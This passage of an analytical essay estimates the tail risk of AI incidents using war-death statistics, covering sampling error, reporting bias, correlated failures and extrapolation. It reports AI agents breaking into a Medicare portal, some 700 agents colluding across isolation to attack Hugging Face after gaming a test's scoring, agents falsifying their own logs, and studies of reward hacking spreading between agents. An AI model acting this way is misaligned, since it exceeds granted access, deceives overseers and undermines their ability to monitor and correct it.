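Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has a wider scope, covering serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, including deaths, serious property damage and violations of fundamental rights. However, the harm from a recruitment system that systematically rejects one ethnic group can't be counted in deaths and has no obvious monetary value. Article 73 reports could therefore add many more incidents, but they wouldn't put the losses on a common scale.

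A law that California passed in 2025 comes closer to specifying severity. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But deaths and serious injuries count towards the same total, so either 51 deaths or 51 serious injuries would meet the definition.

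*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes a US federal incident database at the standards agency NIST, with two reporting tracks modelled on aviation. To support a tail fit, the database would need to record the exact number of deaths and the cost in dollars separately, and use a fixed rule for grouping related failures into events. It would also need to collect moderate incidents as thoroughly as large ones, because the estimate of α uses every incident above the threshold.

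## What do small samples and unreliable reports do to the estimate?

With only 20 recorded incidents, the estimate of the shadow mean is uncertain by a factor of several thousand, even if the model is exactly right. Hundreds more incidents would narrow that range, but they would not correct the bias that arises when large incidents are more or less likely to be recorded than small ones. Even a slight bias can change the estimate severalfold.

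### Sampling error

In the invented record, α̂ was 0.6 with a standard error of 0.13. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.34 to 0.86. The table gives the shadow means for exponents in this range, with the same threshold of 10 deaths and ceiling of 8.3 billion.

| Tail exponent α | Shadow mean (deaths) |
|---|---|
| 0.34 | 10.5 million |
| 0.47 | 890,000 |
| 0.60 | 82,000 |
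| 0.73 | 8,500 |
| 0.86 | 1,100 |

Incidents above the threshold could therefore kill about 1,100 people on average or about 10 million, and 20 observations can't tell us which. (This range relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for so few incidents. An exact calculation gives 0.37 to 0.89 for α, which lowers both ends of the range for the mean but leaves it about as wide.)

The mean is this sensitive because it is roughly proportional to (H/L)^(1 − α), and the ceiling H is 830 million times the threshold L. Lowering α by 0.1 multiplies that term by almost eight. More precisely, a small change in α changes the logarithm of the mean by

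−[ln(H/L) + ψ(1 − α)]

times as much, where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. At α = 0.6 the bracket is 20.5 − 2.6, or about 18. An error of 0.01 in α then changes the mean by about a fifth, and an error of 0.039 doubles or halves it.

To fix the mean within a factor of two, 1.96 standard errors must come to no more than 0.039. Since the standard error is α/√n, the number of exceedances needed is

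n = (1.96 × 0.6 × 18 / ln 2)² ≈ 930

| Exceedances | 95% range for α | Mean known to within a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 to 0.86 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.48 to 0.72 | 8 |
| 331 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 3 |
| 930 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 2 |

The third row uses the sample size of Cirillo and Taleb's war study, which had 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths each. Their estimate is somewhat tighter than the row suggests. If we hold their fitted scale fixed, the standard error they report puts the shadow mean for unrescaled death tolls between about 3 million and 17 million, with a central value of 7.7 million. The extrapolation is shorter for wars because the world's population is about 290,000 times the 25,000-death threshold, rather than 830 million times.

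Raising the threshold for AI incidents would also shorten the extrapolation, but it would discard most of the data. With a threshold of 1,000 deaths, about 510 incidents above it would be enough to estimate the mean death toll above that level to within a factor of two. Only one in 16 incidents with more than 10 deaths is that severe, so collecting 510 would require a record of about 8,200 incidents with more than 10 deaths.

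These figures are all optimistic because they assume that the tail is exactly Pareto above the threshold. An analyst who fits a generalized Pareto curve also has to estimate its scale, which raises the standard error of the shape parameter ξ from ξ/√n to (1 + ξ)/√n. For 20 incidents, the 95% range for α is then about 0.35 to 2. If α were 2, the tail would have a finite mean even without a ceiling, and the average incident above the threshold would kill only a few dozen people.

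Sampling error also raises the average estimate, because an α̂ that is 0.1 too low adds about 430,000 deaths to the mean, while one that is 0.1 too high removes only about 68,000. If many analysts each had a separate record of 20 incidents from the same hazard, their shadow means would average about 400,000 deaths, five times the true figure, although slightly more than half of them would be too low. The shadow mean therefore reduces the sample mean's usual shortfall but introduces an upward bias, so averaging shadow means from several small records can't be relied on to cancel their errors.

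*Estimating Operational Risk Capital with Greater Accuracy, Precision, and Robustness* (2014) finds that estimates of the capital a bank needs are noticeably too high when they are based on a few hundred losses, the most common sample size. With about 1,000 losses, the bias nearly disappears for some severity distributions but is still around 20% for others.

### Do the resampling tests show that bad data don't matter?

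Historians' death tolls are often little more than guesses. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 million to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb accept that their list is full of such figures and that many conflicts are missing, but they argue that their method works despite both problems. They claim that their conclusions would hold even if a third of the data were lost.

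They support this with simulations. In one, they used a version of the jackknife, creating 100,000 samples by randomly deleting up to 10% of the conflicts above the threshold. ξ stayed well above 1 in more than 99% of these samples. In another, they used the bootstrap, drawing 100,000 samples of the same size as the original list and allowing the same conflict to appear more than once. Fewer than 0.5% of these gave a ξ of 1 or less. Finally, they drew each death toll at random from between the lowest and highest historical estimates, which changed ξ only in the later decimal places.

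The last result follows from the use of logarithms. Replacing the lowest estimate of the An Lushan rebellion's toll with the highest multiplies the toll by 4.5 but adds only 1.5 to its logarithm. With 331 conflicts, this changes the average logarithm by less than 0.005, whereas the standard error of ξ is about 0.12. The large number of conflicts also limits the effect. In a record of 20 incidents, the same error in a single toll would move α̂ from 0.60 to 0.57 and raise the shadow mean by about 60%.

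The jackknife is a much weaker test than its 100,000 samples might suggest. Deleting a tenth of the conflicts at random typically moves ξ by about 0.04, but the estimate of 1.5 would have to fall by about twelve times that much to reach 1. Even deleting a third would move it by only about 0.09. Cirillo and Taleb note that ξ fell below 1 only when most of the deleted events came from the upper tail, such as the world wars. So the tests show that α is stable when errors and omissions are random.

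Real omissions aren't random, and Corral objects that resampling "does not correct any bias present in the data". Of the 72 epidemics in the list, 17 killed fewer than 10,000 people, but only two of those 17 are in the first half of the list, which runs to 1813. The only entry between 735 and 1485 is the Black Death, though other epidemics in those seven centuries very likely killed more than 1,000 people. These smaller outbreaks are missing from the list, so they are also missing from any sample drawn from it.

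Cirillo and Taleb defend the war data by arguing that historians could hardly have overlooked a conflict with one or two million deaths, at least in Europe, Asia and Africa, so the missing conflicts must be smaller. That is a good reason to trust the records of the largest wars, but it also means that deadlier conflicts are more likely to be recorded. Their high threshold removes some of this bias. For the better-documented years since 1500, they estimate ξ at 1.41 instead of 1.50. The difference is smaller than the standard error, but it is in the direction we would expect if small wars were missing from the older records. If the scale stayed the same, the lower ξ would reduce the shadow mean by about a quarter.

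A similar check on epidemics is less informative. Corral's fits to the full list closely match his fits to the years 1485 to 2000, but he warns that the gaps may still matter because the shorter list may be about as incomplete as the full one.

### Errors that leave the exponent alone

Some large errors do no harm to the estimate of severity. Suppose that every report understates the death toll by half. The ratios between severities stay the same, and a Pareto tail has the same shape at every scale, so α̂ is still 0.6 on average and the estimated mean above 10 deaths is still 82,000. The error affects the frequency instead. Incidents that killed between 10 and 20 people now fall below the threshold, and the number of exceedances drops by about a third. (With a generalized Pareto tail, a constant factor can also shrink the fitted scale. Halving every toll would then lower the mean by up to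 a third, which is still minor beside the sampling error.)

A database that misses 70% of incidents also gives the right exponent on average, if it misses mild and severe ones equally often. The smaller sample makes α̂ less certain, and the estimated yearly number of incidents will be far too low unless the analyst corrects for the missing reports.

Rounding matters even less. For *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers*, Casolino (2020) searched about 42 million items in the archives of the New York Times and three Italian newspapers for reports of people killed. In the Italian papers, 40 to 46% of the death tolls between 11 and 100 ended in 0 or 5, about twice the share expected by chance. But rounding 47 up to 50 adds only 0.06 to the logarithm of the toll.

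Exaggeration distorts the estimate more when it grows with the size of the event. If reports give a toll of 10 correctly but overstate a toll of 10,000 by 41% and a toll of a million by 78%, the recorded severities, measured as multiples of the threshold, are the true ones raised to a power of 1.05. The exponent then falls from 0.60 to 0.57, and the mean rises from 82,000 to about 137,000. Exaggerating every toll by 78% would have left the mean unchanged.

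### When large incidents are easier to notice

Suppose that the chance of an incident entering the record grows in proportion to x^β, where x is its severity. Under a Pareto tail, the density of true severities is proportional to x^(−α − 1). Multiplying the two gives the density of recorded severities:

x^(−α − 1) × x^β = x^(−(α − β) − 1)

This is also a Pareto tail, but with exponent α − β, so the tail looks heavier in the record than it is. If β is negative, meaning large incidents are less likely to be recorded, the tail looks lighter. The table shows the effect in the example, where the true exponent is 0.6.

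| β | Chance of being recorded, per tenfold rise in severity | Recorded exponent | Shadow mean (deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | falls by 21% | 0.70 | 14,000 |
| 0 | stays the same | 0.60 | 82,000 |
| 0.05 | rises by 12% | 0.55 | 203,000 |
| 0.1 | rises by 26% | 0.50 | 510,000 |
| 0.2 | rises by 58% | 0.40 | 3.3 million |

A β of 0.1 is a small distortion. It would arise if a database recorded every incident with 10,000 deaths and half of those with just over 10, with a steady rise in between. The estimated mean would still be about six times too high. The rise has to stop somewhere, since a probability can't exceed 100%. If it stopped at 10,000 deaths, the estimated exponent would be 0.51 instead of 0.50, because so few incidents are deadlier than that.

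A larger sample doesn't reduce the error from uneven reporting. With 930 exceedances, the sampling error in α is about ±0.039. If the chance of an incident being recorded rose by only 9% with each tenfold increase in severity, that would cause an error of the same size. Past 930 exceedances, the analyst would gain more from studying how incidents enter the record than from collecting more of them.

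Casolino derives the same relation for newspapers and measures how strongly editors favour deadlier events. Above 10 deaths, the number of articles falls with the death toll roughly as a power law. For foreign events with 2 to 10 deaths, the exponent is lower by 0.5 to 1.1, depending on the newspaper. Casolino attributes this to editors ignoring small accidents abroad, on which the papers print only about half the articles that the power law would predict. The effect grows with distance from the country of publication.

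These figures do not directly estimate β for an incident database, because Casolino counts every article about an accident, whereas a database needs only one article to record an incident. But if a β of 0.5 continued above the threshold, it would turn a true exponent of 0.6 into a recorded one of 0.1, and the shadow mean would exceed a billion deaths. The AI Incident Database depends on the same kind of press coverage, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* warns that the database systematically under-represents minor events and over-represents high-profile ones.

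Casolino could detect the bias in the record because it was strongest below 10 deaths and left a visible bend in the curve. If β is constant throughout the tail, there is no bend, because a power law multiplied by a power is still a power law. Goodness-of-fit tests on the recorded data would therefore not reveal the bias.

Measuring β requires a second, more complete source. If a mandatory register showed that the database contained 40% of incidents with about 10 deaths and 80% of those with about 1,000, β would be ln 2/ln 100, or 0.15, and the analyst could add that to the recorded exponent to correct for under-reporting. No register of AI incidents, including California's collision reports, covers that range of severity.

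### When large losses are hidden or late

Companies have good reasons to keep their worst failures quiet, which would bias the estimate the other way. Zou, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Extreme Value Analysis Without the Largest Values*, worked out what happens to the Hill estimator when the top of a sample is missing. They mention insurance as one example, since an insurer's claims data may lack the largest claims because a reinsurer has taken them over. In large samples, the estimate of 1/α shrinks by the factor

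1 − (m/n) ln(1 + n/m)

where n is the number of exceedances that the analyst can see and m is the number of still larger ones that are missing. If the missing events are the top 5%, then m/n is 1/19 and the factor is 0.84. A true α of 0.6 then looks like 0.71, and the shadow mean falls from 82,000 to about 11,500.

The formula is only approximate for a record of 20, but the result is similar. If the deadliest incident, with 2,800 deaths, were concealed, α̂ would rise from 0.60 to 0.69 and the shadow mean would fall by more than three-quarters, to about 18,000. Deleting one of the 20 incidents at random, as in the jackknife, would usually remove a mild one and change the estimate little.

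Zou and colleagues also propose a way to estimate how many of the largest events are missing. When the top values are gone, the estimate of 1/α rises smoothly as the analyst includes more of the data, and the shape of that curve depends on the number missing. For 125 earthquakes that each killed at least 1,000 people between 1900 and 2014, the method gives an estimate of 15 to 20 missing events. When Zou and colleagues removed the ten deadliest earthquakes as a test, the estimate rose to between 25 and 30, close to the expected increase of ten.

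But nobody thinks that 15 earthquakes deadlier than any on record went unnoticed in the twentieth century. Zou and colleagues mention other explanations, including physical limits on earthquakes and better rescue work. The method detects a shortage of very large events relative to a power law, but it doesn't show whether someone hid them or they never happened. It also needs far more than 20 incidents, since the simulations used samples of at least 500.

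Late disclosure has a similar effect if severe incidents take longer to come out. The delay can last months, as a case from Australia shows. On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, using an address meant for tips from the public, and staff there first saw the message the next day.

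The prime minister made the breach public on 23 September, more than three months after it happened. A record that closed at the end of August would not have included it. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the access and says the company should have handled its response better.

Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the acting prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, so this was not a large hidden loss. If minor and severe incidents were all reported three months late, the record would be out of date but the exponent would be unaffected. A single case can't show whether severe incidents take longer to be reported.

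If severe incidents take longer to be reported, growth in AI use leaves a larger share of them missing from the record, because more of all incidents are recent. Suppose that the number of incidents doubles every year and that those with more than 1,000 deaths enter the record 170 days later than the rest, which is the average reporting delay for self-driving incidents in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. At any moment, about 28% of the severe incidents would be missing. The estimated exponent would rise from 0.60 to 0.63, and the shadow mean would fall from 82,000 to about 47,000.

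A thousand deaths would be hard to hide for half a year, but establishing what part an AI system played in them could easily take that long. Financial losses are easier to hide because a company may never have to announce them.

Epidemiologists correct for reporting delays by working out how long past cases took to be reported and scaling up recent counts accordingly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* does this for AI incidents, using one distribution of delays for all self-driving incidents. To keep delays from biasing the exponent, an analyst would need separate distributions for mild and severe incidents, but there are too few severe incidents to estimate their distribution.

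## Where does the comparison with war break down?

The two biggest differences from war are that recorded AI losses are much further below the ceiling and that AI changes faster. One ancient conflict may have killed a fifth of humanity, while the deadliest incident recorded as an AI failure appears to have killed 346 people. The abilities of AI systems now change within months. Analysts can partly correct for some of the other differences, for example by merging related failures into one event. The hardest question is whether small AI incidents and a catastrophe would have the same cause. If they wouldn't, a tail fitted to small incidents can't predict the catastrophe, however good the data are.

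### The distance to the ceiling

The deadliest conflict in the war data, the Three Kingdoms wars, killed about 19% of the people then alive. The tail that Cirillo and Taleb fitted therefore reaches the ceiling, the death of everyone alive, at only about five times the worst recorded loss.

The largest documented death toll from AI appears to be from the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020) attributes 346 deaths to the plane's automated control system, which the entry's AI-generated summary calls "AI-driven".

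| Record | Deadliest event | Share of the ceiling | Distance to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars, rescaled by population | Three Kingdoms wars, 1.35 billion deaths | 19% | 5 times |
| Wars since 1900, rescaled | Second World War, 228 million | 3% | 32 times |
| Epidemics, not rescaled | Black Death, 137.5 million | 1.8% | 56 times |
| Wars, not rescaled | Second World War, 73 million | 1% | 99 times |
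| AI incidents | Both 737 MAX crashes, 346 | 0.000004% | 24 million times |

If we exclude the 737 MAX crashes because the plane's control system followed a fixed rule, the remaining incidents each killed one or a few people, and the maximum possible loss is then billions of times the largest recorded loss.

A long extrapolation magnifies any error in the exponent α. If α is off by 0.1, the predicted odds of an event at the ceiling, relative to one as large as the worst on record, are off by about 18% for rescaled wars and by a factor of more than five for AI incidents.

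The war estimate relies heavily on events larger than any on record. With the published parameters, wars deadlier than the Three Kingdoms account for about 63% of the recomputed shadow mean of 30.5 million deaths. The estimate from the invented record of 20 AI incidents relies on such events almost entirely. Events with more than 346 deaths account for all but about 50 of the 82,000 deaths in its shadow mean.

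The factor of five makes the war data look better than they are. The Three Kingdoms wars lasted about 60 years, and Cirillo and Taleb warn that historians often group separate conflicts under one name. They mention a rule that would split any conflict longer than 25 years, though they call the cut-off arbitrary. If the rule split the Three Kingdoms wars into three equal parts, each part would be about one-sixteenth of the ceiling. But the distance for AI is still more than 200,000 times as long as the longest distance for war in the table, a factor of 99.

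### A hazard that changes within months

The war data span two thousand years, while most AI incident records date from the last decade. Even over that short time, the process behind AI incidents may have changed too much for a single statistical distribution to fit all the records.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how fast AI models have improved at carrying out cyberattacks. AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported, while the next best model completed only half of the steps on average.

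By December, two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest cyber range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

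The institute also measures the longest cybersecurity tasks, in human expert time, that models can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. The article adds that newer models have beaten the projections.

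If the exponent changes too, pooling old and new incidents gives the wrong estimate of the present hazard. Suppose half the incidents in a record date from when α was 0.8, and the other half from after it fell to 0.5. The formula averages the logarithms, so it gives an α of about 0.62 for the whole record and a shadow mean of about 62,000 deaths. The shadow mean at the present α of 0.5 is 510,000 deaths.

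However, we don't know that α has fallen. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results measure what the models can do, not how much harm they cause in public use. Greater capability might also make incidents more frequent without making the tail heavier. Wang's tests of language models give some support for this, since harder questions produced more errors at every level of severity but left the slope about the same on average.

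Cirillo and Taleb tested whether the war data had drifted over time by counting records, events larger than every earlier one. If events are independent and their distribution never changes, the nth event has a 1/n chance of being the largest so far, whatever the shape of the tail. A list of 565 wars should then contain about seven records, and the war data looked consistent with that. The same test would be of little use for AI because there are too few incidents. Twenty incidents should produce 3.6 records on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so an analyst who counted six could not tell whether the hazard was getting worse or the count was due to chance.

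A defender of the comparison can answer that war changed too. The Romans could not have started a war that reached Australia, and nobody had nuclear weapons before 1945. Cirillo and Taleb also write that people now have the technology to reach the ceiling. Yet the exponent for wars since 1500 is close to the one for the whole period, which suggests that the shape of a tail can stay similar even when weapons change greatly.

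That answer works for the wars people have fought. No war in the data involved an exchange of nuclear weapons between two armed states, so we can't use the stable exponent to estimate how deadly such a war would be. The nuclear example therefore reveals a weakness in the war estimate more than it supports an AI estimate. The timescales also differ, because historians have had eight decades to observe wars in the nuclear age, while an AI model may be obsolete before anyone has recorded 20 serious incidents involving it.

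### Failures that happen together

The usual formulas for the uncertainty of α assume that incidents are independent, but many companies now build on the same few models, so one flaw can cause harm in many places at once.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system that has a one in a thousand chance of causing a death in any year. If the systems fail independently, the chance of more than 10 deaths in a year is about one in 100 million. If they all run the same model and fail together, the average is still one death a year, but one year in a thousand has 1,000 deaths.

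*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It identifies dependence on a few models as the only threat of a new kind for insurers. Hurricanes also cause many claims at once, but they start outside the insured businesses and meteorologists can measure their strength. A faulty model has no such external trigger and no obvious scale of severity. No product in the comparison covers the resulting build-up of losses across many insured companies.

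Using several AI providers protects against shared failures less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of tests. If they chose at random, they would match a third of the time. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that the number of providers may overstate how varied a system's failures will be.

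Some of the evidence for shared failures is weaker than it looks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 yes-or-no questions. But two excellent forecasters who both give an event a 10% chance will err in the same direction if it happens. So part of the correlation comes from surprising events rather than shared flaws. The evidence that models agree on wrong answers has a similar problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

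AI agents can also influence one another. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents did things together that none could have done alone. The attack grew out of their joint efforts to trick the test's automated scoring.

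It isn't clear how much the agents led one another to misbehave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that found it may therefore have been unusually open to persuasion.

Experiments can separate the influence of other agents from an agent's own prior inclination, because the researcher decides what each agent sees. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a rule. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the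 others.

The spread of cheating had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Vaid used only programming tasks and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. So dependence varies with the model and the setting, and an analyst can't estimate it once and apply that estimate to later systems.

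Related incidents provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the 20 invented incidents came from four models, five from each, and the logarithms of severities from the same model had a correlation of 0.5. The record would then provide as much information as about seven independent incidents. The standard error of α would rise from 0.13 to 0.23, and the 95% range would run from about 0.14 to 1.06.

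War researchers deal with dependence by merging related events. Cirillo and Taleb count the attack on Pearl Harbor and the Battle of France as parts of the Second World War because neither was independent of the other. An AI analyst could likewise count all the failures caused by one flaw in a model as a single event, or the actions of the 700 agents as one attack. This makes the remaining events more nearly independent, but it leaves fewer of them. Merging also can't account for large shared failures that haven't happened yet. A record from a time when companies used many different systems would still understate the tail once they all used the same one.

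### One cause or several?

A single power law from small events to the largest has a simple interpretation. Imagine that an incident grows in steps, that each step multiplies the harm by g, and that the chance of going on to another step is always q. The chance of getting through k steps is q^k, which gives a power law with

α = ln(1/q)/ln g

At α = 0.6, about a quarter of the incidents that reach any given severity go on to become ten times worse. Going from 10 deaths to the death of everyone takes almost nine tenfold steps. Extrapolating the tail that far means assuming that the chance stays at about a quarter at every step.

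Wars do seem to grow by this kind of process. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, studied yearly battle deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. They found that large wars become large because the fighting escalates. These wars seldom start with intense fighting and don't last unusually long. Each additional year, a war has about a 10% chance of roughly doubling in intensity and a 1% chance of becoming ten or more times as intense. Falls of the same size are about equally likely.

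To test this, the researchers simulated civil wars by drawing a duration, a first-year death toll and a series of yearly changes from the historical data. The simulated wars matched the real distribution of sizes without any fitted parameters. When the researchers kept the fighting at its first-year level, the simulation produced too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths. The evidence on wars between states is less direct, because the data contain few of them. When the researchers multiplied the first-year tolls of civil wars by 20 and let the intensity change twice as often, the simulation reproduced the largest interstate wars.

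Large civil wars tend to lose intensity, whereas large wars between states are as likely to escalate as to calm down. In the step model, q falls as a civil war grows, so there are fewer extremely large civil wars than the power law for interstate wars would predict. Clauset and colleagues suggest that a single country's population and the rebels' limited resources may restrict how large civil wars become.

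For AI incidents, q (the chance of another tenfold step) could either rise or fall as the harm grows. It should fall when a faulty product injures people, because its maker can recall it. But it might rise if a system could copy itself or resist being shut down. Suppose q were a quarter up to 10,000 deaths and a half beyond that. The mean would be about 2.8 million deaths, compared with 82,000 if q stayed at a quarter. Yet only about a quarter of records with 20 incidents would include one that killed more than 10,000 people.

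The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence that AI incidents can escalate from small beginnings. It started with agents trying to cheat on a test, and more than 50 of them were using the message board within a few hours. But nobody died, so we can't learn from it how the chance of further escalation changes as the death toll rises.

A catastrophe might also happen without smaller incidents leading up to it. The physicist Didier Sornette calls an outlier a "dragon king" if it has its own mechanism and doesn't fit the distribution of smaller events. One of his examples is Paris, which is far larger than the sizes of other French cities would suggest. A centralised state concentrated its government there, and no other French city grew in quite that way.

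Dragon kings, which are extreme events produced by a separate mechanism, add deaths to the mean that the fitted tail doesn't account for. If one exceedance in 100,000 were a dragon king that killed everyone, such events would add 83,000 deaths to the mean, doubling the estimate from the invented record. A record of 20 incidents would have only a 0.02% chance of containing one. From 20 incidents without one, an analyst could conclude with 95% confidence only that dragon kings make up less than about 14% of exceedances.

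Perrier (2025) models this idea mathematically in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*. The model has a control parameter c, which might stand for computing power or the strength of attacks on a system's safeguards. The system is stable and the loss is zero while c is below a critical value c*. If c rises above c*, the system jumps to a new state and the loss can be very large. In this model, incidents from below c* contain no information about the size of losses above it.

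Perrier concludes that the losses have a Pareto-like tail, but that depends on how the losses change beyond the threshold c*. If the loss is greatest just past c* and falls off as (c − c*)^(−b), it has a Pareto tail with α = 1/b for almost any distribution of c. If the loss instead grows as (c − c*)^b, it has a Pareto tail only when c has one. In Perrier's worked example, the loss grows from zero as the square root of c − c* or some power of it, so there is no jump. The model uses no data, and nobody has identified the control parameter for a real AI system. Perrier's advice is still sensible, since monitoring such a parameter, if it exists, would be more useful than counting incidents.

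Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that war also has many causes, and they do not assume that a single process generates all conflicts. A mixture of causes does not undermine the estimate if each produces a similar tail, and the largest wars do lie close to the same curve as the smaller ones.

AI incidents may be a more dangerous mixture than wars. Suppose nine in ten come from ordinary product failures with α = 1.5 and one in ten from a mechanism with α = 0.5. Pooling them would give an estimate of α = 1.25, which implies a mean of about 50 deaths per incident. The true mean would be about 51,000, nearly all of it from the rarer mechanism. Estimating α separately for each mechanism would fix this error, but a record of 20 incidents would contain only about two from the rarer one.

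### Scaling by exposure

Cirillo and Taleb rescaled war deaths by population partly to answer Pinker on his own terms, but they agree with the psychologist Robert Epstein's objection to such rescaling. Epstein argued that if only relative numbers matter, two million war deaths in a year might seem satisfactory once the world has nine billion people.

For AI, the obvious counterpart to population is exposure, meaning how much people use or depend on the systems. No single measure of exposure covers every kind of system. It could be distance travelled for driverless cars, users or conversations for chatbots, and tasks carried out without supervision for agents. A model that controls a power grid could endanger millions of people while having only a few users.

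Exposure to AI also grows far faster than population. Losses from Boudicca's revolt, the oldest war in the data, are multiplied by 37 because the population grew by that factor over almost two thousand years. If AI use doubled every year, the multiplier would pass 37 in just over five years.

Rescaling at that speed can create a heavy tail even when all incidents are equally severe. Suppose that AI use doubles every year, the number of incidents grows in proportion, and every incident kills 12 people. The share of incidents more than t years old is 2^(−t), and rescaling multiplies the toll of an incident t years old by 2^t. The rescaled tolls therefore follow a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1, the threshold at which the mean becomes infinite.

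Analysts can avoid this by using exposure to estimate frequency, without rescaling the death tolls. Having more cars on the road doesn't make each crash deadlier. Rescaling makes sense mainly when a flaw reaches every user of a system, since the same flaw would now affect more people. Even then, the right multiplier is the growth in that system's users, not in AI use generally.

### Disasters that leave no record

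Historical records can't include human extinction, because no one would be left to write them. People looking back will always find that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was tiny or large. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. It means that the absence of past extinctions is poor evidence that extinction is unlikely.

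The share of the mean that a record kept by survivors would miss depends on the shape of the tail near the ceiling. In the invented record, events that leave fewer than 5,000 survivors account for about 9% of the shadow mean under Taleb and Cirillo's transformation, and survivors would miss that share however long they kept records. Under hard truncation, the missing share is negligible.

The shadow mean is partly protected from this problem because it relies on small and moderate incidents, which survivors can count. That protection fails if the conditions that cause many moderate incidents also make extinction more likely. The histories with the most incidents would then be the least likely to have survivors, so the remaining records would understate the risk.

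People can only study AI incidents that humanity survived. The resulting bias in the record so far must be small unless the risk of extinction has already been high. If the chance that AI would have killed everyone by now was 1%, ignoring this selection effect would change the probability of any particular record by at most about one percentage point. The bias is also small for most of the war data, because no ancient war could have killed everyone. The effect matters more for the future, since people can't wait for an extinction to improve their estimate.

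A milder problem is that an AI system can interfere with the evidence. In the Hugging Face case, agents researched ways to alter the logs of their own actions. METR found that they had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. Governments have destroyed records of their wars too, but historians can often compare accounts from both sides, while investigators of an AI incident may have only the system's own logs.

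### Where the comparison is least bad

The comparison works best for harms that have a stable cause, affect separate victims and have a sensible measure of exposure. Everyday errors by AI products come closest to this. Leung and colleagues rate hallucination (a model making up false information) and model drift (accuracy declining as real-world conditions diverge from the training data) as meeting all six of their conditions for insurability, which include independent losses and a limited maximum loss. These ratings are judgments and aren't based on claims data.

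Even hallucinations are independent only while different customers get different errors. Leung and colleagues give the example of a model update that introduces false answers to a certain kind of question. Every company using the model would then have the same problem on the same day, making it one of the shared failures that Leung and colleagues consider hardest to insure.

Losses from AI-assisted fraud are another reasonable candidate. They are measured in money, usually affect separate victims and have the same basic cause as older frauds, although better models may change their size. For crashes of automated vehicles, distance driven is a clear measure of exposure, and most crashes involve one vehicle at a time. But the ceiling on losses from a single crash is low, so an ordinary average already works fairly well unless vehicles fail together.

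## Do other ways of estimating the tail do better?

Other methods are more reliable than the shadow mean for some narrower questions, such as how likely a loss above a certain size is, or what a policy with a payout limit should cost. But none can estimate the average severity of an AI catastrophe without an assumption in place of the missing data. Analysts can use the tail of another hazard, average over many possible tails, or ask experts to judge written scenarios. Insurers mostly avoid the problem by refusing to cover losses above a limit.

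### Borrowing the tail of another hazard

A lookalike distribution describes an older technology and stands in for AI until there are enough AI data to replace it. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* proposes two ways to build one. The simpler way is to assume that an AI system fails exactly as the machine it replaces did, then refit the curve as AI failures come in and test whether it still suits them. The other way, used for the warehouse robot mentioned earlier, adds a heavy tail to the older machine's losses:

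F_AI(t) = (1 − ε) × F_old(t) + ε × F_ext(t)

Each F is the probability that a loss is at most t. F_ext describes the extreme failures, and ε is the share of all failures that are extreme. Experts choose ε and the shape parameter ξ.

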